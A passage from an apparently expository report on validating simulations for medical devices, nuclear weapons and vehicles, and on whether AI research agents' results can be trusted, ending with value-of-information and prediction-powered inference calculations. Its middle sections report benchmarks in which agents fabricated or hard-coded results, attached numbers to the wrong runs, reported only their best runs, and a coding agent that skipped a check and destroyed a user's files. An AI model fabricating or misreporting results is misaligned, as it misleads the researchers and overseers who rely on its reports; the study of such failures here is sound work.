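3. **Model influence.** This is high, because the simulation is the only evidence about the longer plates.
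4. **Decision consequence.** This is medium, because a plate that fails could injure the patient or require another operation.
5. **Credibility goals.** The combined risk determines how rigorous the work must be on 23 factors, such as how many plates to test and how to measure the uncertainty.

In a second case, the company adds pre-curved plates. It also bends real curved plates in the laboratory, so the simulation has only medium influence. The permitted error is 10 percent, compared with 5 percent when the company relies on the simulation alone.

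To verify the simulation, Park and Lee divided the virtual plate into small elements and shrank them until the results changed by less than 1 percent. The type of element mattered more than the size. The simplest type made the virtual plate 17 percent stiffer than the real plates, and a more flexible type reduced the difference to 2 percent. The titanium and the equations were the same in both cases, so most of the 17 percent was numerical error.

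For validation, they bent five real plates and discarded one result because the plate slipped.

| Quantity | Average measurement | Simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness (newtons per mm) | 57.65 | 58.93 | +2.2% |
| Force at which the plate starts to bend permanently (newtons) | 111.01 | 113.88 | +2.6% |
| Force after 10 mm of movement (newtons) | 143.28 | 136.46 | −4.8% |

Every error is below 5 percent, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because Park and Lee used the same four plates to adjust the model and then to test it. They set the friction between plate and rollers at the value that best matched these measurements. With half as much friction, the force at 10 mm would have been 9 percent too low, and with three times as much, 12 percent too high.

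Park and Lee also compared each error with the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the simulation. The force at which permanent bending starts passed this check, but the "bending strength" failed. The bending strength is that force multiplied by 8 millimetres, which should scale the error and the uncertainty equally, so the two should pass or fail together. Park and Lee say the multiplication amplifies the error more than the uncertainty, but the results differ because the uncertainty they used for the measured strength, 4.5, is only about a third of eight times the uncertainty in the force. The check also becomes easier to pass as the measurements get noisier, so a fixed limit on the error is sensible as well.

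The simulation predicted that the extra holes would change the results by less than 0.2 percent. This was easy to predict because the rollers stay the same distance apart whatever the length of the plate, so the extra length sticks out beyond them and bears almost no load. The testing standard already allows plates of different lengths to count as one sample if their cross-section is the same. This case is Park and Lee's best example of a simulation replacing a test, but they still conclude that someone would have to test the longer plates before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence.

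The results for the curved plates suggest that this caution is reasonable, since validating a simulation on one shape evidently doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on a similar shape. With the curve facing one way, the simulated stiffness was 6.8 percent too high, about three times the error for the flat plate. That error is within the 10 percent limit but above the 5 percent limit for a simulation used alone.

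Percentage limits also don't account for how close a prediction is to the point where the decision would change. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes comparing the simulation's error with the distance between its prediction and the level at which blood cells are damaged. In the invented electrolyte example, the prediction for A was 12 and the requirement was 8.5, which leaves a margin of 3.5. The agent's predictions for the five liquids were wrong by up to 4, so it should measure A. If the requirement had been 5, the margin would have been 7 and the agent could have relied on its prediction.

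### What the FDA accepts

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final guidance, though it consists of recommendations. It follows V&V 40 and expands it into nine steps. As Pathmanathan explains, a manufacturer first defines the question, the context of use and the risk. It then plans its evidence and explains why the expected results would be enough, ideally discussing this with the FDA before doing the work. Afterwards it judges whether the actual results are enough and reports them. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder to accept whatever error turns up.

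The guidance also lets manufacturers compare a simulation with results in living patients or animals, or with population data, whereas V&V 40 assumes a controlled bench test. This matters for simulated clinical trials, in which a virtual device treats a group of virtual patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* points out that V&V 40 provides for only one source of comparison data, which is awkward for such a trial. The guidance sets no required level of accuracy, since that depends on the device and the decision.

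The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, and excludes models that learn only from data. If a model combines the two, the guidance covers the physics part. It therefore doesn't apply to a language model's prediction that a heart valve won't crack. If a language model set up a physics simulation of the valve, the guidance would presumably cover that simulation, as long as the manufacturer could supply the same evidence as for any other simulation.

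For drugs, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* proposes a similar procedure for AI models, with seven steps. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the risk again depends on how much the model contributes to the decision and how bad a mistake would be. The FDA published it in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

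Other activity in 2026 produced principles and questions but no binding rules. In January, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten principles for using AI in drug development, as Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reports. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes the departure of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer, which left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In mid-November, the FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework for AI as something it was working towards. (Under an executive order, it now calls AI "super intelligence".)

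### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

As Galison explains, the designers of the first hydrogen bombs could study fission in reactors but had no controlled source of fusion, so they used Monte Carlo methods to simulate it on early computers. They still exploded the bombs to find out whether the designs worked, and Castle Bravo produced more than twice its predicted yield.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories have since assessed the ageing stockpile by taking sample weapons apart, doing experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and running simulations. The old tests remain essential because the laboratories can check whether a program reproduces their results. When Los Alamos scientists simulated the Castle Bravo test with modern codes, they could compare the result with the measured yield.

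The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* describes it as comparing a measure of performance with what the weapon requires, while allowing for all relevant uncertainties. One simple way to express the comparison is

$$\frac{\text{predicted performance}-\text{required performance}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

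Suppose a component must deliver at least 100 units of energy, and the simulation predicts 130, give or take 15 (all invented numbers). The ratio of margin to uncertainty is 30/15 = 2, so there is room for error. Years later the material has aged, and nobody is sure how it now behaves. The prediction is still 130, but the uncertainty has grown to 40 and the ratio has fallen to 0.75. The laboratory can no longer be confident in the component, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. It can either change the component to increase the margin or experiment on aged material to reduce the uncertainty.

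The uncertainty estimate covers only what somebody has thought of, as with Kelvin's range for the age of the Earth. Judging whether to trust the whole analysis is a separate task, and the same volume notes a gap in the guidance on this at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories.

This case supports replacing tests less strongly than it seems to. The United States stopped testing mainly for political reasons, before anyone had shown that simulation was as good. The approach also works best for weapons that closely resemble ones already tested. Replaced parts and ageing gradually make a weapon less like the tested ones, and a completely new design would differ from them much more.

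### Aircraft seats and vehicle approval

Aircraft manufacturers can usually do the physical test, so aircraft rules are a better guide to when regulators will accept a substitute. Under US rules for large passenger aircraft, a new type of seat must protect a dummy in physical crash tests, including one with a forward deceleration of 16 times gravity. For a new version of a seat, the manufacturer may instead submit an analysis based on crash tests of a similar seat. Manufacturers must also test aircraft structures unless experience has shown that their method of analysis is reliable for that kind of structure.

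The European Union allows virtual tests for some of the requirements a new vehicle must meet. The carmaker first has to do a physical test and show that the simulation gives comparable results.

All these rules rely on real crashes or loading tests of something similar, and a person has to judge what counts as similar. Moving a seat's armrest probably doesn't matter much, but a new frame material might change how the seat breaks. This judgment is difficult, as the bone plates show, because just curving a plate tripled one of the errors. If the regulator doubts a seat, though, the manufacturer can crash-test another one, which the nuclear laboratories can't do with a warhead.

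Carmakers also exchange simulations with their suppliers long before approval. The industry association prostep ivip (2025) published methods for rating the credibility of these simulations, so that decision-makers know how far to trust them. The ratings help companies work together but don't give anyone the right to skip a test.

### Simulators that learn from data

A learned simulator is trained on examples to predict how a system behaves, so nobody has to write down the equations. Developers usually validate it by holding back some of the examples from training and checking its predictions against them. This check is valid only for cases that resemble the examples.

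Suppose a program learns from a one-metre pendulum that never swings more than 10 degrees to either side. Each full swing takes about 2.0 seconds, whatever its size, so the program may well learn that size doesn't matter. It will predict the timing of the swings held back for validation almost perfectly. But a swing that starts at 90 degrees takes about 2.4 seconds, 18 percent longer, and the user could not detect the program's error from the validation results.

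The program that solves the pendulum equation gets this case right, even if its developers also checked it only on small swings, because the equation holds for large ones. This is the main reason to trust physics-based models further from their data. But they can also be wrong when their assumptions fail. If the weight hangs on a string and someone releases it from above the horizontal, the string goes slack and the weight falls. The program would show a smooth swing because the equation assumes a taut string.

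Developers can combine physics-based models with machine learning. Pathmanathan mentions physics models that contain a learned part, and machine-learning models trained on the output of a physics simulation. The second kind can be much faster than the original simulation, but comparing the two only shows how well the model copies the simulation. A perfect copy of the older blood-damage equations would still be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so someone has to compare the copy, or at least the original, with measurements from real blood.

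People also use language models as simulators, for example to predict what a program will print or how a group of voters will respond to a message. The best validation so far compares many such predictions with real results. Accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar cases, as it did for the model in *MLE-World*. That model's training tasks were known, but users of a general-purpose model rarely know what it was trained on, so they often can't tell whether a question is within its range. Park and Lee could specify that they had validated their simulation for one family of titanium rib plates in one bending test. A language model will estimate the strength of a twelve-hole plate as readily as that of an eight-hole one, whether or not anyone has checked its answers for either.

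A laboratory could still apply the logic of V&V 40 to a language model. It would choose one narrow question, have the model predict results the laboratory has measured but not published, and compare the errors with the largest error acceptable for the decision. The result would apply only to that question and similar cases. It would no longer be valid once the developer replaced the model, because the new version might make different mistakes.

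For many physical questions, having the agent run an established physics simulation is probably better than asking it for the answer. But the agent can still introduce errors. One of the 23 factors in V&V 40 is "use error", which includes mistakes such as typing in the wrong stiffness for titanium. Park and Lee addressed it by having colleagues review the main inputs and outputs. When an agent writes the inputs, runs the program and interprets the results by itself, there may be no colleague to catch such a mistake.

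## What goes wrong when research agents do not check their conclusions?

An agent that sets up an experiment and interprets the output usually also writes the report. Suppose its report gives electrolyte A a conductivity of 12. The agent may have made the number up after the lab robot broke down. It may have copied the number from the wrong row, so that 12 is the conductivity of B. Or it may have reasoned its way to 12, believed it, and never sent A to the robot. The reader sees the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. Software that fills in numbers from the results files would prevent the copying error, but it wouldn't stop an agent from believing something it never tested.

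### Invented results

In the most often quoted figure, from May 2025, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80 percent of cases. The study collected 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and tested how well AI systems could take a topic from idea to finished paper. The percentage is based on few cases, because the experiments were run by a single agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten of the topics. It also combines made-up results with results that were invalid for other reasons. One recurring cause was that the agent's code crashed and the agent used made-up or unverified results instead.

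Another way to invent a result is to hard-code it, or write the answer into the program. A program can print "accuracy: 0.91" without training anything, and testing whether the code runs won't catch this. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 tasks based on 51 published AI papers. It used a language model to check each agent's logs for hard-coded, fake or placeholder data, and discarded the runs that failed before testing the code. Some agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, which still earned them partial credit for design. The best agent completed only 0.5 percent of the experiments correctly with working code. The agents had 40 minutes per task and used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

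By May 2026, the results depended heavily on the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each in a set-up called ResearchArena. Two of the researchers then compared each of the 117 papers with its code, logs and results.

| Agent | Paper doesn't match the files | False references | Too few experiments |
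|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

A paper counts in the first column if its numbers differ from the recorded results, or if it describes settings or components that the code doesn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with other methods that it had never run. It also planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and finished fastest, in about 4 hours compared with 13 for Claude Code. Codex planned fewer than 6 and often presented its work as a pilot study. Part of its better record may come from these modest plans, which leave fewer missing results to fill in.

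Reading only the papers would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). When AI reviewers could also open the files, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85.

### Numbers from the wrong run

The most recent test has a higher failure rate than *MLR-Bench*, but it sets a much stricter standard. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. They knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace back to a log. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all the conditions the scientists set. GPT-6 Astra passed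 the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

Agents have not necessarily become less honest since 2025. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) re-analysed the judgments behind these figures. Each paper was judged on about 18 integrity criteria and failed if it missed even one. Opus 5.5 met 90 percent of the criteria on average but still failed on 11 papers. Papers failed the criterion against hard-coded values only 1 percent of the time, but failed the one requiring the paper to match the code 52 percent of the time. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

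The judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it graded its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas Astra had passed 6. OpenAI's agents still had the cleanest papers, so Astra's lead is probably not only due to bias towards its own papers, but the pass rates depend on which model grades the papers.

The researchers also traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers by hand and found that 53 had no proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something else. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but this was the score of the older method it was meant to improve on. Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. The other 6 numbers were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues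 conclude that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values attached to the wrong experiment.

The study's control test makes that conclusion less certain. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented number will often match one of them by accident. To measure this, the researchers deliberately made reported values wrong by changing their final digits, and 88 percent of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and those matched as often as the altered ones, about 47 would have turned up anyway, and 47 did. One of the study's examples looks like such an accident. A paper reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. The fidelity of 0.9992 is much harder to explain by chance, because the matching entry measures the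 same thing. Agents do misattribute numbers, but this evidence doesn't show how often they do that rather than make them up.

Checking that a number occurs in the files is nearly useless. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct, but it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. A language model shown the same evidence accepted far more of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that described something other than what the text claimed. Among numbers not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were correct.

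The program certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for the other seven agents. It could check only four of Astra's papers. Opus 5.5 was in the low group, although the official judge rated it almost as highly as Sol. The judge looks at only a few headline numbers in each paper, so Opus 5.5 may report those correctly but be less careful with the rest.

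This kind of tracing requires the agent's files. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of the 24 research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The "Robot Scientist", which ran yeast experiments two decades ago, did better by recording its hypotheses and the origin of its results in a machine-readable form.

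### Errors caught before the final draft

The July 2026 case studies are the best evidence that an agent's final paper can contain no misrepresentation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing time for experiments. An orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and delegated parts of it to subagents.

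The researchers read the agents' raw exchanges and code and found five cases in which a subagent had made up or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before they reached a final draft. The researchers found no attempt to hide or distort evidence to make a conclusion more attractive. Instead, the agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when experiments went badly. They also supplied a script to reproduce every reported result.

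The researchers examined only two papers, but much more closely than anyone could examine 135. The same model, Opus 4.8, did much worse in Lee and colleagues' study, where all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check. But the two teams used different tasks and software and looked for different things. A paper that claimed ten seeds instead of nine would fail in one study and might not count as misrepresentation in the other, so the comparison can't prove that the orchestrator made the difference. Still, the orchestrator needed only an instruction to check, and it caught five false results that would probably have gone into the papers otherwise.

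### Conclusions that nobody tested

Both papers were still clear rejections, and one of them made a claim that its experiments couldn't support. The task was to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to warn when new data differed too much from the data the model was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap".

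The agent hadn't invented or mislabelled anything here. It had tried six approaches and given up on all of them within the first fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It could have tested the claim further, since more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline and it finished with 59 percent of its model budget unspent.

The agent's own AI reviewer had also warned it that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. In both projects, the agents responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more cautious but didn't provide the missing evidence. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

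An untested conclusion is harder to catch than an invented number because there is no record to check it against. A program can compare 0.9992 with a results file, but noticing that six failures are too few takes knowledge of the subject. Even a careful, honest agent can reach an untested conclusion, and two statistical effects make this more likely.

### Why the best-looking idea disappoints

Suppose an agent has 100 ideas for improving a program and predicts how much each would help. The true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction equals the true gain plus a random error with the same average and spread. The predictions are unbiased, since each is as likely to be too high as too low.

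The agent picks the idea with the highest prediction. Adding the errors makes the predictions more spread out than the gains, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, so the top prediction averages

$$2.51\times\sqrt{2}\approx 3.5.$$

Half of the variation in the predictions comes from real differences between the ideas and half from error. On average, then, half of any prediction is real, and the chosen idea delivers

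$$\frac{1}{1+1}\times 3.55\approx 1.8.$$

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It comes entirely from the selection. An idea can rank first because it is good or because an error happened to favour it, and usually both contribute.

In this example, the chosen idea falls short of its prediction about 99 percent of the time, but it still improves the program about 99 percent of the time, so the agent was right to pick it. The best of the 100 ideas would produce a gain of about 2.5, and the agent gets roughly 70 percent of that without running anything. The agent would be wrong to report the gain as 3.5, or to spend money that only a gain of 3.5 would justify.

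The gap between the predicted and actual value of the top-ranked idea grows with the number of ideas. With 10 ideas, the top one has a predicted value of about 2.2 and an actual value of 1.1. With 1,000, the predicted value is 4.6 and the actual value is 2.3. An agent that can easily produce many ideas will therefore overestimate its top choice by more, even if its individual predictions are no worse.

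The agent can correct for this by shrinking its predictions, as with those in the Autolab study. Here, it should halve them. But finding the right amount requires comparing earlier predictions with measured results. The agent can instead run the chosen idea once and use the new result, which the selection hasn't distorted.

The curse can return if the agent runs the experiment many times and reports only the best result. Suppose a change to a training program has no effect, and the agent runs the changed program 20 times with different seeds. The best run will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average. Something similar happened in InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Epoch AI that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise. Agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement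 remained once the researchers removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow. All the reported numbers came from real runs, so tracing them to the right files would not have revealed the problem.

### How errors build up over many steps

Research also involves long sequences of steps that depend on one another. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, the chance that *n* steps are all right is

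$$0.95^n.$$

If each step has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 77 percent for 5 steps, 60 percent for 10, 36 percent for 20 and 8 percent for 50. An agent that reviews its steps one at a time will find each one convincing, although the final answer is probably wrong after 14 steps. In real projects, many mistakes do no harm, but one early mistake can also make all the later steps wrong, as when GLM carried a sign error through a group of linked physics problems.

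Now suppose the agent stops halfway through a 20-step project and measures something that would come out differently if any of the first ten steps were wrong. If it finds an error, it repeats those steps until they pass. With a perfect check, only the last ten steps can still go wrong, so the chance of a correct result rises from 36 to 60 percent. This takes about seven extra steps on average, plus the measurements.

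The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it catches 80 percent of faulty first halves, 88 percent of the first halves that pass are correct, and the final result is right about 53 percent of the time. That is still most of the improvement a perfect check would give.

The calculation holds only if the check can find errors the agent missed. An agent that rereads its own reasoning may accept the same false assumption, and so may a second model, since different models often make the same mistakes. A measurement avoids this because its result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. In one of the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had settled on its main claim before it tested a rival method with the same training budget. The result overturned the claim, and the agent dropped it.

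A single unchecked step can destroy a user's files. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that can run commands on the user's computer, and asked it to move a set of files into a new folder. By Gupta's account on GitHub, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the folder's name instead. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

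The agent eventually looked for the files, couldn't find them, and told Gupta that it had failed "completely and catastrophically". The later commands would all have been correct if the folder had existed. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked the result of each command that changed something before relying on it. Here, that would have meant listing the folders on the disk after the first command, which takes less than a second.

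## How can an agent decide whether an experiment is worth running?

Gupta's agent had no good reason to skip such a quick check, but it is harder to decide whether a six-day charging test is worth running. Decision theorists work out how much better they expect a decision to turn out if someone runs the test first. They call this the value of information and weigh it against the time and resources the test takes.

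### The value of a test

Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that electrolyte A will work in a new battery. Ordering A gains 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) if the agent is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. Not ordering gains and loses nothing. Without a test, ordering is worth on average

$$0.95\times 10-0.05\times 100=4.5,$$

so the agent should order. With a perfect test, it would order only if A works, which brings in 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. The test is therefore worth 5. If a mistake costs only 10, ordering without a test is worth 9, and the test adds just 0.5. The agent is equally confident in both cases, but the test is worth ten times as much in the first.

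For the general formula, write *a* for an action, *e* for a possible test result, and EU for expected utility, an average of the outcomes' values in which likelier outcomes count for more. Then

$$\text{VOI}=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;-\;\max_a EU(a).$$

The sum is the average value, over the possible results, of taking the best action after each result. The last term is the value of the best action without the test. The test is worth running if the difference is greater than what the agent gives up to run it, including any loss from waiting.

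A bigger possible loss makes the test more valuable only until the loss reaches 190. Above that, a bigger loss gives the agent a stronger reason not to order without a test, but it doesn't make the test more valuable. For example, if a mistake would mean a loss of 300, ordering without a test is worth −5.5, so the agent wouldn't order. The perfect test is then worth 9.5, and it would still be worth 9.5 if the loss were 3,000.

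Health economists use the same calculation to decide whether a new treatment needs another trial. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes the value of perfect information as the most a health system would pay for more evidence. This upper limit lets an agent reject some tests without estimating their accuracy. If a laboratory charges 6 for a test that would be worth 5 even if it never made a mistake, the agent shouldn't buy it.

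*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also defines the value of learning just one of several unknowns. Suppose A works only if it conducts well enough, which is 98 percent likely, and stays stable, which is 97 percent likely. If these are independent, A is again about 95 percent likely to work. With a loss of 100, learning about stability alone is worth 3 and learning about conductivity alone is worth 2. But the robot can measure conductivity quickly, while stability takes six days, so the agent should probably test conductivity first and skip the stability test if A fails.

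Real tests also make mistakes. A test as accurate as the charging test described earlier would pass 95 percent of good electrolytes and 10 percent of bad ones. This test is worth about 4 if a wrong order costs 100, but nothing if a wrong order costs 10. A failed test would lower the agent's confidence from 95 to 51 percent, but in the second case the possible gain and loss are equal, so 51 percent is still enough to order. The agent would order whatever the result.

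### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The value of information is therefore never negative, and it is positive if some result would change the decision. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published an early version of the argument in 1931.

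Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. Each horse is equally likely to win, so it is best not to bet. But A has a three-quarters chance of winning if it rains, and B has the same chance if it is sunny. Someone who first listens to an accurate weather forecast can bet on the likelier winner and gain 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25 on average.

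Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the proof to a government's choice of tax systems. A government that may pick a different system for each state can do at least as well as one that must pick a single system for the whole country, because it could always pick the same one everywhere. Test results correspond to the states. An agent that has seen a result can still do what it would have done anyway, so choosing the best action for each result can't be worse on average than choosing one action for all of them. It can be worse on a particular occasion, such as when a good electrolyte fails its test.

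The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence is free, which means that it costs no money, time or missed opportunities.
- Gathering it doesn't affect whether the available actions succeed. The theorem doesn't cover a test that damages the only battery. Nor does it cover cases where other people react to the agent's gathering information, which, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recounts, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed can make people worse off.
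- The agent maximises expected utility and has exact probabilities.
- It is certain that it will update those probabilities correctly, by Bayes' rule.
- It can tell exactly what it has observed.

Neth argues that nobody should be completely certain how they will update on new evidence, because how someone will reason tomorrow is a question of fact. Suppose a wrong order costs 10, and a free but crude test fails 20 percent of good electrolytes and 60 percent of bad ones. After a failure, electrolyte A is still 86 percent likely to work, so the agent should order it anyway. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the agent will overreact to a failure and drop A, running the free test costs it 0.4 on average. An AI system that tends to overreact to noisy results has a good reason to fix that before gathering more of them.

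Ahmed and Salow's own example concerns the last assumption. They imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows its position to three neighbouring directions. For 60 cents, someone can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand points to an odd-numbered direction, or a similar bet on even. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the bet on even seems worth buying, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same happens at every position, so it is better not to look. The example works only if the person can't tell which three directions are left. Otherwise they could pick the middle one, which is always correct. Eyesight may work that way, but an agent that reads a number from an instrument's output file shouldn't have this problem.

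So for most decisions about experiments, the only good reason to skip a test is its cost. The theorem doesn't help an agent estimate that cost or the probabilities in the formula.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Suppose the agent says it is 95 percent sure, but it is right only 80 percent of the time when it says this. A perfect test costs 6. The agent calculates that the test is worth 5, so it skips the test and orders A. On average this loses 12, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Testing first would have earned 8 on average, or 2 after paying for the test. The agent calculated correctly, but its overconfidence left it 14 worse off on average.

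Small differences in confidence matter most when an agent is nearly certain. An agent that would otherwise act should value a perfect test at its chance of error times the loss from an error. If it reports 99 percent confidence instead of 95, the value of the test falls from 5 percent of that loss to 1 percent. It also takes a long record to tell the two levels apart. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time would still make fifty correct statements in a row about 8 percent of the time, so such a run doesn't establish that a claim of 99 percent is accurate.

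If an agent's stated confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, as with the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, the laboratory should ignore it and use the agent's overall success rate. If higher confidence goes with better results, the laboratory can replace each stated figure with the measured success rate for predictions made with that level of confidence. Either way, the laboratory needs a record of how often the agent was right, and that record can mislead if the agent chose what to test.

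### Why some checks should be random

Choosing experiments by their value of information favors cases where the agent is unsure or a mistake would have serious consequences. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions. It is unsure about 200 and 99 percent sure of each of the other 800. The laboratory tests the 200 and accepts the rest. If the agent is right about its own reliability, about 8 of the accepted predictions are wrong. If its true error rate on them is 10 percent, 80 are wrong, and the laboratory can't discover this from the 200 test results.

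Now suppose the laboratory also tests 40 of the 800, picked by a random number generator. If the true error rate is 10 percent, the laboratory has a 78 percent chance of finding at least three errors. If the agent's 99 percent confidence is correct, that chance is less than 1 percent. Finding three or more errors would therefore be strong evidence that the agent's confidence is too high.

These checks also give evidence of how reliable the agent's other predictions are, which helps it decide whether to act on the hundreds that nobody will test. A calculation that counts one decision at a time leaves this benefit out. Suppose acting on a correct prediction gains 10 and acting on a wrong one loses 100. For a single prediction that is 99 percent certain, a test is worth only 1. But acting on each untested prediction gains 8.9 on average if the agent is right 99 percent of the time, and loses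 1 on average if it is right only 90 percent of the time.

The agent shouldn't pick the random cases itself, because it might pick ones that are easy to check and less likely to be wrong. Statisticians have a similar rule for studies with missing measurements. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that the simplest methods need the measured cases to be a random sample. More flexible methods let the chance of measurement vary, as long as every kind of case could be measured.

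The laboratory can therefore still concentrate on doubtful cases. Here it tests every doubtful prediction and one in twenty of the confident ones, so each error it finds among the confident ones represents about twenty. If it finds four such errors, it should estimate that 80 of the 800 confident predictions are wrong. It can't make this correction if it never tests confident predictions. Similarly, agents that predict first and run only the candidate they rank highest, such as the one Zheng and colleagues built, never learn whether a candidate they rejected would have done better.

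### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

The same random sample can also correct the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate an average from many predictions and a few measurements. Suppose an agent predicts the conductivity of 10,000 mixtures, and its predictions average 9.0. A robot measures another 100 mixtures, picked at random from the same collection, and the predictions for these are 1.5 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 9.0 − 1.5 = 7.5.

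In symbols, there are *N* mixtures with only a prediction *f* and *n* mixtures with both a prediction and a measurement *Y*. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

If the predictions are all too high by the same amount, the second term cancels the error. More generally, the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are. Their quality affects only how much the estimate varies from one sample to another:

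$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

When there are many predictions, *N* is large and the first term almost disappears, leaving the variance of the prediction errors divided by the number of measurements. Without predictions, the numerator would instead be Var(*Y*), the variance of the conductivities. The predictions therefore help if their errors vary less than the conductivities do.

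Suppose the conductivities have a variance of 4. The table gives the number of measurements needed, alongside plentiful predictions, to match the precision of 100 measurements alone. Each error variance equals Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*), where Cov measures how much two quantities vary together.

| Predictions | Var(*f*) | Cov(*Y*, *f*) | Variance of errors | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
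| None | – | – | 4 | 100 |
| Explain half the variance, right size | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| The same predictions, doubled | 8 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| The same predictions, tripled | 18 | 6 | 10 | 250 |
| Unrelated to the measurements | 4 | 0 | 8 | 200 |

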